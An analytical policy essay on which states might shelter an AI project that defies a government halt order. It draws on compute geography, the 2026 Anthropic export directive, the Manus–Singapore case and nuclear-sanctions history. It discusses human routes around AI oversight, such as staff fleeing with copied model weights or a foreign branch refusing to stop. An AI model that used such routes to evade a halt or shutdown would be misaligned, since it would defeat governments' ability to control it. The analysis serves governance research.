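# Compute havens: which states would shelter an AI project fleeing a halt order, and why

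## What is a compute haven, and what would a fleeing AI project need from one?

A compute haven is a state that offers an AI project both the computing capacity and the political protection to continue work that another government has ordered it to stop. A halt order is a binding government order that an AI project stop training a model or running one that has already been trained. The state that issues the order is the home state, and a state that lets the fleeing project work on its territory is the host state. A project that continues there in defiance of the order is a sheltered project.

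A fleeing AI project depends on compute and model weights. Compute is the specialized chips that train and run AI models, along with the power and buildings the chips need. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model if they have enough compute. Building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, takes so much compute that few countries could host the work.

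No state has sheltered a frontier project from a halt order. Claims about which states would do so are based on where the chips are today, on older cases in which states sheltered money, data or scientists, and on inference from what governments want.

A compute haven is a state that refuses when a project's home state asks for the work to stop. It remains a haven only as long as it keeps refusing while the home state and its partners apply penalties. Light AI rules alone don't make a country a haven, since a state with hardly any AI law could still close a project within days of a call from Washington. A state with strict rules could also shelter a foreign project by exempting it, if it wanted the project badly enough.

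A host's power to refuse a halt order comes from territory. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, argue that states with AI compute inside their borders are better placed to impose their rules on it than states without. Enforcing a country's laws on computers abroad is difficult, and other states may contest it. They are writing about regulation, but the same advantage would help a host that wanted to protect a project. The advantage is limited, though, because a data center in the host state may belong to an American company that will obey an American order. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the activities of a country's companies from the activities on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnamese territory four. They warn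 that neither connection alone establishes government control.

### What a host can decree

A frontier project would need six things from its host. A government can grant some of them immediately, but others take time or depend on foreign suppliers.

| Need | What a government can decree | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Running chips | Permission to operate; use of state-owned machines | Chips that are not yet in the country |
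| Power | Land, permits, priority on the grid | The time it takes to build |
| Replacement chips | Import permission and money | Foreign makers' supply and foreign export licences |
| Staff | Visas, residence, refusal to extradite | Researchers' willingness to come and stay |
| Banking | A local bank licence, state funds | Dealings with banks that need the home state's market |
| Refusal to cooperate | All of it | Freedom from the consequences |

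*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which modelled the economics of data centers for the Carnegie Endowment, found that how quickly a site gets electricity matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, and that a company should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open a year sooner. Major projects move fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Governments control permits, but construction also takes time. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Even that pace is far too slow for a project that must stop within days, so a useful host needs to have the site beforehand.

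Replacement chips are even harder to provide, because the largest AI projects elsewhere keep adding computing power. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data center has risen faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a host that began with a site equal to the world's largest but could never add another chip would have about 30% of the record capacity after one year and 9% after two. A host government could not fix this by decree because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all AI computing power depends on a single Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms).

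### Where the compute is

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, the country whose halt order would matter most. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, as of October 2026, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries together. The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so much of its shortfall in compute comes from weaker chips. The estimates rest largely on customs records, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an older dataset and a different method, found a similar split, with about 75% of the performance it covered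 in the United States and 15% in China.

The gap is starker among the largest single sites. The table gives their IT power (the electrical capacity for computing hardware) and their compute in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The American figures are from Epoch AI's data center database, the Chinese figures from its *AI data centers updates*, and the Abu Dhabi projection from its *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

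| Site | Country | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | United States | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | United States | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | United States | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Huawei Wuhu | China | 197 | 53,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 | 81,000 |
| Stargate UAE, projected for early 2028 | United Arab Emirates | 1,000 | 2,021,000 |

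Power estimates for individual sites are rough, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 has about eighteen times the compute of Horinger, too large a gap for an error of that size to explain. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted only three Chinese sites among the 60 or so on Epoch AI's list in July.

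Chips also differ in the work they suit. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues recorded which Nvidia chips three American and three Chinese providers offered in each of their cloud regions (clusters of data centers whose computers customers can rent). They divided the world into a "Compute North" equipped for training, a "Compute South" whose chips are better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries with no public cloud AI compute. Only 30 countries had cloud regions with AI chips. Outside the United States and China, 15 countries offered the A100, a chip from 2020, and only the Netherlands offered the H100, then the newest. The other countries with AI chips offered only the V100, from 2017.

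This census left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and it counted regions without knowing how many chips each one held. It is also three years old, and a list of possible havens needs newer data. The United Arab Emirates then had three cloud regions with no AI chips in any of them, so it counted as a compute desert. Malaysia had one region, with V100s. Today Epoch AI tracks two large sites in Malaysia, and the Abu Dhabi project, if it stays on schedule, will have more compute in 2028 than any site now running. A country can evidently go from nothing to training capacity within about five years if foreign governments allow the chip exports.

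### Could an American company get out?

In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the AI safety group Redwood Research argues that the president could, and probably would, block a company from moving abroad to escape the American government's leverage. Such a company would have to take its chips, money, staff and intellectual property with it, because renting from American cloud providers would leave it subject to that leverage.

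The chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on exporting sensitive goods, which the president can tighten without Congress. A company that ships its own chips across the border is exporting them, even if nobody sells anything. It would have to move millions of chips out of data centers that officials can easily watch, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. Buying new chips abroad would hardly be easier, because Washington can threaten to deny American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplies the company.

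The United States could cut off the company's money under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, on finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Violators can go to prison. The company would also lose its American accounts and investors. It couldn't use any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States, so it would struggle even to pay salaries.

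Redwood Research concedes that these measures probably would not stop individual staff from leaving with their private money. But hundreds or thousands of people could not move in secret, and their knowledge alone would probably not be enough to compete with the companies that stayed. Taking intellectual property, including the weights, would be a crime. Redwood Research also thinks the theft would be hard to hide, since a highly capable model with no large training run behind it would look suspicious. An allied host would not necessarily be safe either, as the United States has used secondary sanctions (penalties on third parties that deal with a sanctioned country) to get the European Union to follow its policy on Iran.

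This argument is convincing for a whole company, but some of its premises are weaker than its conclusion. Those premises show where a project might still get into a host state.

One difficulty is the location of the compute. Redwood Research found no good estimates of where every frontier company's chips are, and assumes that a large share are in the United States. National figures make that plausible but don't settle it for any single company. A related difficulty is that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The typical developer therefore has few chips to move. Leaving is harder because the chips' owners are also subject to American law, and the project would have to rent chips from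 someone else when it reached a host state. A lot of the world's compute is not used by the top labs, as Epoch AI has observed, though presumably most of it already has customers.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute and nearly half of what Colossus 2 holds. A host state might therefore have a large number of chips that the home state never licensed. But the smuggled chips arrived in many shipments, so the estimate does not show that a closely watched company could do the same.

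Redwood Research argues that a company that fled would fall behind its American rivals unless it was already far ahead. Of the argument's premises, this one fits a halt order worst. A project under such an order can't keep working at home, and if the order covers every laboratory in the country, its rivals have stopped too. The project might then gain by fleeing even if it kept only a tenth of its compute. The argument is also specific to the United States, because few other home states have anything like Washington's power over chip supply and the world's banks.

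### Three kinds of arrival

If this is right, a project could reach a host as a whole company, as a group of staff with copied weights, or as a foreign branch that already has compute. None of these has happened under a halt order, so we can only infer how likely each one is.

A whole company is very unlikely to arrive from the United States. Such a move is somewhat easier to imagine from a smaller home state, or before a halt order is issued. The company would need everything in the table of needs at once, on a scale that hardly any host could supply. The five largest AI data centers in the world are all American, and Colossus 2 alone has more power capacity than the city of San Diego uses on average. The host would also have to accept a more public quarrel with the home state than other arrivals would cause, since the company's departure would be front-page news for weeks.

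A group of staff fleeing with copied weights is more likely. Staff can cross borders, unlike data centers, and a halt order would leave some researchers angry and out of work. Most would presumably stay, because copying the weights would make them fugitives. Those who fled would want visas, a refusal to extradite them, a way to get paid, and chips. Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training a new one, so at first a country in the Compute South might have enough for them. Staying at the frontier would take far more, and they seem unlikely to get it. The group would also have little to bargain with except the weights, which a host may value more than the people who brought them.

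The foreign branch looks like the most plausible route to a sizeable sheltered project, though more so in 2028 than now. A branch already has chips, power, staff and a bank account in the host state, so it would need little more from the government than a refusal to cooperate with the halt order, at least until its chips grew old. Stargate UAE is the clearest example of the physical arrangement, though nothing suggests that OpenAI or the Emirati government intends to use it this way. Epoch AI thinks that the Abu Dhabi company G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them, and reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A halt order would bind OpenAI as an American company, and its managers could tell the branch to stop. For work to continue after that, the owner of the chips and enough of the local staff would have to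 defy both Washington and the parent company, and the owner would risk its next delivery of chips.

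## Have governments already offered AI companies shelter?

No government has offered an AI company shelter from a halt order, but two episodes from 2026 are somewhat similar. Politicians and officials in Germany, Britain and Austria tried to attract the American company Anthropic while it was in a dispute with its own government. China forced the American company Meta to give up Manus, an AI company that had left China for Singapore the year before.

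### The German letter and the British plans

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, fell out with the US government in late February over its military contracts, which prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company remove those clauses. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American company, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its services. According to DW's *AI: Could Germany adopt Anthropic?* (2026), Anthropic challenged the designation in court and said it could lose billions of dollars. But the designation did not order the company to stop training or running its models.

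By March 12, about two weeks later, Matthias Mieves, a German member of parliament, had proposed bringing Anthropic to Europe. Mieves is the digital policy spokesperson of the Social Democrats, the junior party in Germany's governing coalition, and had no power to make the company an offer himself. He wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to offer Anthropic a new base in a major European city, such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, and to bring together European investors, including public bodies such as pension funds. He also asked that the Commission and leading European countries guarantee to work with the company in future.

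Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told DW that he liked the idea but thought it unrealistic. Anthropic's main investors include Amazon and Google, and the company depends on American cloud providers and capital markets, so moving might endanger its contracts and funding. Abbou also doubted it had much reason to move, since demand for its products was soaring despite the loss of government work. He preferred a joint AI laboratory in Europe, which might keep European researchers from leaving for American companies. Mieves also thought his proposal was unlikely to succeed. He said he had made a radical proposal because German politicians talk about digital independence without making a concrete plan.

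The British plans were more modest. In April, staff at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology were working on proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and list its shares in London as well as in the US. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, which follows a Financial Times report, says that the prime minister's office supported the work and that officials meant to present the plans to Amodei when he visited in late May. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wrote to Amodei inviting the company to move to the city. By then a US judge had temporarily blocked the blacklisting, though the wider dispute continued.

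Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the officials were asking for more of what a company its size might do anyway. Even so, one person who knew of the proposals called the dual listing "the dream", and London had yet to attract a big AI company to its stock exchange. Britain had reason to be interested, because it has no homegrown rival to the top American laboratories. The state-backed AI lab it had announced the month before was to get £40 million, while investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. But Anthropic would still have been subject to American law, even with a bigger British office and a second listing.

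### The June 12 directive and the Austrian letter

The next American measure was much closer to a halt order. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organizations. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off that night for every customer, including Americans.

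Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

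The directive did not order Anthropic to stop training. It only restricted who could use two of the world's most capable models, but in practice this took them out of service. Anthropic complied the same day and then negotiated. This is probably the best evidence so far of how a frontier company reacts when its home state takes its models out of service. It is weaker evidence about a permanent order, because a company that hopes to have its product back within weeks has little reason to flee.

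The European Commission objected mildly to the directive. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also held talks with Washington about restoring European access.

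Austria wanted to go further. Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalization, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, proposing that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He said Europe offered the company legal certainty, access to the European market, capital and compatible values. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (June 28) notes that Pröll did not explain how this could happen and expected people to doubt that it was possible. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) points out that he left open whether he meant a European subsidiary, a stake in the company or something looser. The Next Web also saw a conflict with the EU's usual preference for European companies such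 as the French model-maker Mistral.

A European subsidiary would not have solved the problem that prompted the letter. The directive bound Anthropic as an American company and covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so an engineer in Vienna would have lost access along with everyone else. To keep the models running, Europe would have needed a copy of the weights on European machines and an operator willing to defy the US government, and Pröll's published proposal included neither.

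The US government was already easing its restrictions on Anthropic when news of the letter came out. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 the Commerce Department had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations. On June 30 the department lifted the remaining restrictions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the public had been without Fable 5 for 18 days. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic got its models back by agreeing to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the US government.

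The status of the three European approaches in late 2026 is unclear. Virkkunen's office had not publicly answered Pröll by June 29, and Anthropic did not respond to DW or Reuters in time for their reports on the German and Austrian letters. The court's temporary block, and then the agreement with the Commerce Department, eased the pressure that had prompted the approaches. That presumably made a move to Europe less attractive, if it was ever attractive.

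The German and Austrian letters each appeared within about sixteen days of the American action that prompted them, and all three approaches came from states friendly to the United States. Letters and draft plans take little effort, which helps explain the speed. Of the six things a fleeing project would need, the Europeans mainly offered help with money and with a place for staff to work. As reported, their proposals included no chips or power supply, although Anthropic would need a huge amount of both. The Europeans also did not promise to refuse an American demand, perhaps only because Anthropic had not asked for protection. It was fighting its government in court and in negotiations, and no European state had to decide whether to keep a model running against an American order.

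### Manus moves to Singapore

Unlike Anthropic, Manus left its home state. It makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as coding or market research with little supervision. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that Manus builds no model of its own and runs its agents on Western companies' models. It was therefore far easier to move than a frontier project would be.

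The Beijing company Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025. That spring, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, and the US Treasury Department soon raised questions about American money going into a Chinese AI company. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer. According to a University of Technology Sydney analysis (UTS, 2026), only 40 of its 120 employees went, all core engineers, and the company laid off the rest. As a Singaporean company, Manus was no longer subject to American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI, and it also hoped to be free of Chinese rules on sending technology and capital abroad.

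Accounts differ on whether Beijing had agreed to the move. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) says Manus reportedly obtained approval, while The Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind US2 billion buy of AI startup Manus* cites people familiar with the matter who said the company never sought it. Manus worked from Singapore for about five months without any public challenge from China.

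That changed when Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion and said no Chinese ownership would remain. On January 8 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The Star's *Beijing blocks US$2bil sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (2026) reported that Beijing feared other promising companies would follow Manus out of the country and the best Chinese AI technology would end up in the United States.

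In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On April 27 the commission banned foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal.

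Manus's staff had by then moved into Meta's Singapore offices, so China was ordering an American company to give up a Singaporean one whose employees already worked for it. Meta insisted the purchase had been legal but prepared to comply. Semafor suggests Meta may not have wanted to risk the billions of dollars it earns each year from advertising in China. In early June, Meta cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

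### What Singapore did

Singapore treated the sale as ordinary business. On February 3, the month before China barred the two founders from leaving, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong told parliament that the competition regulator was not reviewing it. Gan's answer, published as *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* (2026), described acquisitions as a common way for start-ups and their investors to cash out. Not everyone was so relaxed. Andre Low, an opposition member of parliament, complained that Manus had used Singapore's business environment opportunistically and then cast it aside, as reported in the Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?*

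Singapore's government did not comment publicly on the Chinese order until July 6, more than two months later. Chee Hong Tat, the national development minister, then said that China had not violated Singapore's laws and that Singapore respected the national security considerations of both China and the United States, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026).

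In August Gan answered a more general question about foreign governments' power over companies based in Singapore, without mentioning Manus. He wrote in *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026) that a state breaches Singapore's sovereignty if it enforces its laws there without consent. But he added that Singapore expects companies to obey the laws of every country where they operate, and that it helps foreign authorities with their investigations where its own laws allow.

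China could respect that limit and still get its way, because the founders were in Beijing when officials stopped them from leaving and Meta had Chinese revenue to protect. Singapore therefore never had to choose between protecting Manus and handing it over, so its silence is poor evidence of what it would do if a home state asked it directly to close a project. Gan's willingness to help foreign investigators is slightly better evidence, and it suggests that Singapore might not shelter such a project.

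Other Chinese companies have found that a base in Singapore gives limited protection. TikTok set up its international headquarters there while it fought the threat of an American ban, and the clothing retailer Shein became a Singaporean company before a planned share sale in New York. According to Fortune (2026), neither strategy worked. The economist Feng Qu told the Financial Times that such moves seem to work better for small companies than for well-known ones. That would count against a frontier AI project, whose arrival would be widely noticed.

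### How Manus returned to Chinese ownership

In August a group of Manus's former investors bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion. Benchmark stayed out, and the Chinese technology company Tencent took over its stake and became the largest shareholder, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). The travel ban seems to have been meant to ensure that the separation went through. Chinese regulators told Manus that it could keep operating once it had split from Meta, and they planned to let the founders travel again, according to *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, which cited the Financial Times.

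Manus announced on September 1 that it was independent again, with its founding team still in charge. As part of the split, the company told certain users in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that, to meet regulators' requirements, it would delete data they had generated since late December.

Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that by October 8 the company had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, and both founders were free to travel. Its overseas headquarters is still in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing. A person close to the deal told the newspaper that Chinese regulators had achieved their aim and that the company was now mainly Chinese-owned.

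China undid the sale without sending officials into Meta's Singapore offices. A home state that has no power over a company's computers abroad may still be able to pressure its founders, or a business partner with something to lose. A sheltered project would be harder to pressure this way. Xiao and Ji answered the summons, presumably because they did not see themselves as fugitives. Researchers who had defied a halt order would be unwise to go home for a meeting. However, their host state could also impose exit bans on them.

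The Chinese order also dealt with who could own Manus, and did not require the company to stop any technical work. Manus was not doing frontier training, and Beijing was content for the business to continue under owners it accepted. A change of owners would hardly satisfy a government that considered the work itself too dangerous. It would need the project closed, so it would probably put far more pressure on the host state than China put on Singapore.

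China's response may make the next departure harder. Its regulators planned to require government approval before technology companies accept American capital, and they told the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun not to take it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Star. Semafor reported in May that both companies were considering giving up their overseas holding structures. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, says that Beijing also warned the founders of AI companies against transferring talent abroad. Leaving before a halt order is easier than leaving after one, but a state that has already lost a valuable company may start watching for departures long before it issues such an order.

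## What would a host state gain, and what could it lose?

Singapore never had to answer a direct demand to close Manus. A host state that received such a demand would compare what the project was worth with what a refusal might cost. It would shelter the project if

E + pS > qL

where E is the money the project brings, S is its strategic value to the host if it succeeds, and p is the chance of success. L is what the host loses if the home state and its partners punish it, and q is the chance that they do. E, S and L must be in the same units, though these need not be dollars. Nobody has measured these terms for a real host, so the inequality is mainly useful for showing which facts would matter and how much.

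### What goes into each term

E includes investment, rent, taxes and wages. For a rich host it is probably the smallest term, and it could be negative, because the host might have to pay the researchers and buy the chips itself if the home state cut off the project's money.

S is whatever the host could do with frontier AI, from cyber operations to faster weapons research. A wide halt would raise it, because the sheltered project might then be the most advanced one still running. (A leader who feared losing control of the AI would count some kinds of success as a loss.)

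The chance of success, p, depends mostly on compute, staff and time. It is lower if the host can't get more chips while developers elsewhere keep building.

A host can escape punishment even when everyone knows about the project, so q depends on more than whether the home state finds out. The United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear program after 1979 because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, as Matthew Fuhrmann points out in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of a book on American nonproliferation policy. A state with a useful military base or a lot of oil might hope for the same treatment. A host might also expect the home state to change its mind, since the June directive against Anthropic lasted only 18 days.

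L counts only what the host would lose by sheltering the project. A state already under heavy sanctions has less left to lose, and it may expect those sanctions to continue whatever it does. In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2024) similarly argues that governments with nuclear programs have little reason to comply if they expect punishment either way.

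### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how the terms work together and are not estimates for any real state.

| Host | E | p | S | q | L | E + pS | qL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent host | 3 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.7 | 60 | 23 | 42 | Refuses |
| Dependent host, more promising project | 3 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.7 | 60 | 53 | 42 | Shelters |
| Isolated host | 3 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.9 | 4 | 5 | 3.6 | Shelters |

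The dependent host relies on the home state for chips, trade and perhaps defense. It refuses a project with a 0.2 chance of success, but would accept if it estimated the chance of punishment at below about 0.38, or if the project's chance of success rose above 0.39. Money alone would be unlikely to change its decision, because E would have to rise from 3 to more than 22.

The isolated host accepts a project that will almost certainly fail. Even if punishment were certain, it wouldn't deter the host, which would lose 4 and expects to gain 5. To deter it, the home state would have to find something else to take away, enough to raise the host's loss, L, to about 5.6.

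In this example, the willing host is the one least able to help, because the example assumes that a state gets its chips from the same countries that could punish it. That is true of many possible hosts, but not of a rival power that makes its own chips. The result also depends heavily on S, which is the hardest term for outsiders to estimate. If the dependent host's leaders valued success at 200 instead of 100, they would shelter even the weaker project.

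The inequality compares only average outcomes, but a ruler who might lose power in an economic crisis would probably give L extra weight. It also treats its terms as independent, although an export ban on chips would raise L by hurting the host's economy and lower p by hurting the project's prospects.

### Does dependence deter?

If the inequality is roughly right, states that depend heavily on the home state should mostly refuse. There are no AI cases to test this on. The nearest substitute is the history of states that considered building nuclear weapons against American wishes.

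*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) concludes that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The paper draws on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programs. By the late 1970s Congress had passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, so governments that depended on the United States could anticipate the penalty and usually didn't start a program. Sanctions looked useless because the governments that went ahead were mostly ones that American sanctions could not hurt much.

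According to Brown University's profile of the researcher Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country. Saunders and colleagues report that the book finds sanctions succeeded against only three of 22 programs that were already running.

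Sanctions can still stop a running program if the government misjudged the penalty when it started. South Korea and Taiwan began before the American laws of the 1970s and did not expect sanctions, so they underestimated the probability q. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down when many countries joined the sanctions and the loss L was larger than they had expected.

This suggests that a home state should make its threats before any host commits itself. A government that openly shelters a project has probably already allowed for the penalties it expects, so repeating the threats will add little. Washington's threats over nuclear programs were believable because it had laws to back them. A halt order might be issued in a hurry without such a law, and possible hosts would then have to guess at q.

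Critics accept much of this but doubt that sanctions were the only cause. Fuhrmann notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, only a few years before the laws Miller emphasizes, so it is hard to separate their effects statistically. Miller did control for treaty ratification, and the pattern held. Julia Macdonald points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology also formed a group in the 1970s to restrict sales. She adds that the book has less evidence about what foreign governments believed than about what American officials did. Taiwan may have taken the threats seriously and continued anyway, hoping to hide the program or fearing that Washington would abandon the island regardless.

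Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, is more skeptical. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have learned much from these two cases. Both countries also returned to suspicious nuclear work after Washington punished them. But Lanoszka's main conclusion is close to Miller's: it is easier to deter a state's interest in nuclear weapons than to remove it later.

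### Can an ally's threats backfire?

Military protection is another form of dependence, but the evidence that it makes states obey their protector is more mixed. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) examines West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that American protection alone was not enough to end it. Washington also had to threaten to withdraw that protection and promise to keep it if West Germany complied. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

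Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found the German case convincing but asked why a dependent ally would start a program if it could foresee such threats. Miller's suggested answer is that Washington had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation before the 1970s. The first AI project to flee might benefit from similar doubt about enforcement, because no home state has a reputation for enforcing halt orders.

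Lanoszka raises a harder problem for Gerzhoy. If allies want nuclear weapons because they fear abandonment, a threat to abandon them could make them want the weapons more. In the inequality, such a threat would raise L, but it could also raise S, since an ally that expected to defend itself alone would value powerful AI more. Lanoszka thinks economic and technological pressure works better. Withholding advanced chips is an obvious example, and it would not directly expose an ally to invasion.

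North Korea is the clearest case of a state that pressure failed to stop. It began its own nuclear weapons program around the end of the 1970s, after the Soviet Union and China had refused to help it build a bomb, and it chose a reactor that ran on natural uranium so that it would need little from abroad. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, argue that most theories of proliferation underestimated it because they gave too little weight to a state's ability to withstand pressure. China opposed the bomb but also resisted strong sanctions, because it feared that the regime would collapse and refugees would cross the border. North Korea tested its first device in 2006.

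An isolated state would have more trouble developing frontier AI than North Korea had building a reactor. North Korea could design the reactor around the materials it had, but it has no comparable way to make the chips a frontier AI project needs. It might be as willing to host a project as the isolated state in the example, and as unlikely to succeed.

A nuclear program belongs to the state that runs it, and that state's leaders may think their survival depends on it. A foreign company's AI project would usually matter less to them, at least at first, so milder threats might be enough. But a bomb program takes many years, so a protector has time to apply pressure, while an AI project with copied weights might be useful within weeks.

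### From withheld chips to airstrikes

Allied pressure means the penalties and inducements that the home state and its partners can apply to a host state. The mildest serious penalty would probably be refusing new licences to export advanced chips to the host. Control over chips is unusually concentrated. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the nuclear goods covered by international export rules has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. However, refusing licences would not immediately affect chips already in the host state.

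Trade and financial sanctions would reach further. American secondary sanctions would make it risky for foreign companies to deal with the host, even if their own governments disagreed with the halt. Miller warned in 2024 that this power may be weakening as states learn to avoid the dollar and American banks. Great-power rivalry also makes it harder to pass sanctions in the UN Security Council. Both trends would lower L for a host that had another large economy to turn to.

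The home state could also withdraw troops, arms sales or a promise of defense, with the risks that Lanoszka describes. It could go further and use force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The methods they discuss range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. They are writing about great powers, but a small host would usually be an easier target.

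In a 2023 essay in *Time*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed in 2025 that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. If those two countries acted together, a host state would have no obvious source of replacement chips or protection.

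Unlike sanctions, sabotage can stop the work without changing the host's mind. It therefore lowers p, the chance of success, as well as raising the possible loss. If the dependent host in the example expected sabotage to cut p from 0.5 to 0.25, its expected gain would fall from 53 to 28, and it would refuse. Sabotage could also work against an isolated state that had no trade left to lose.

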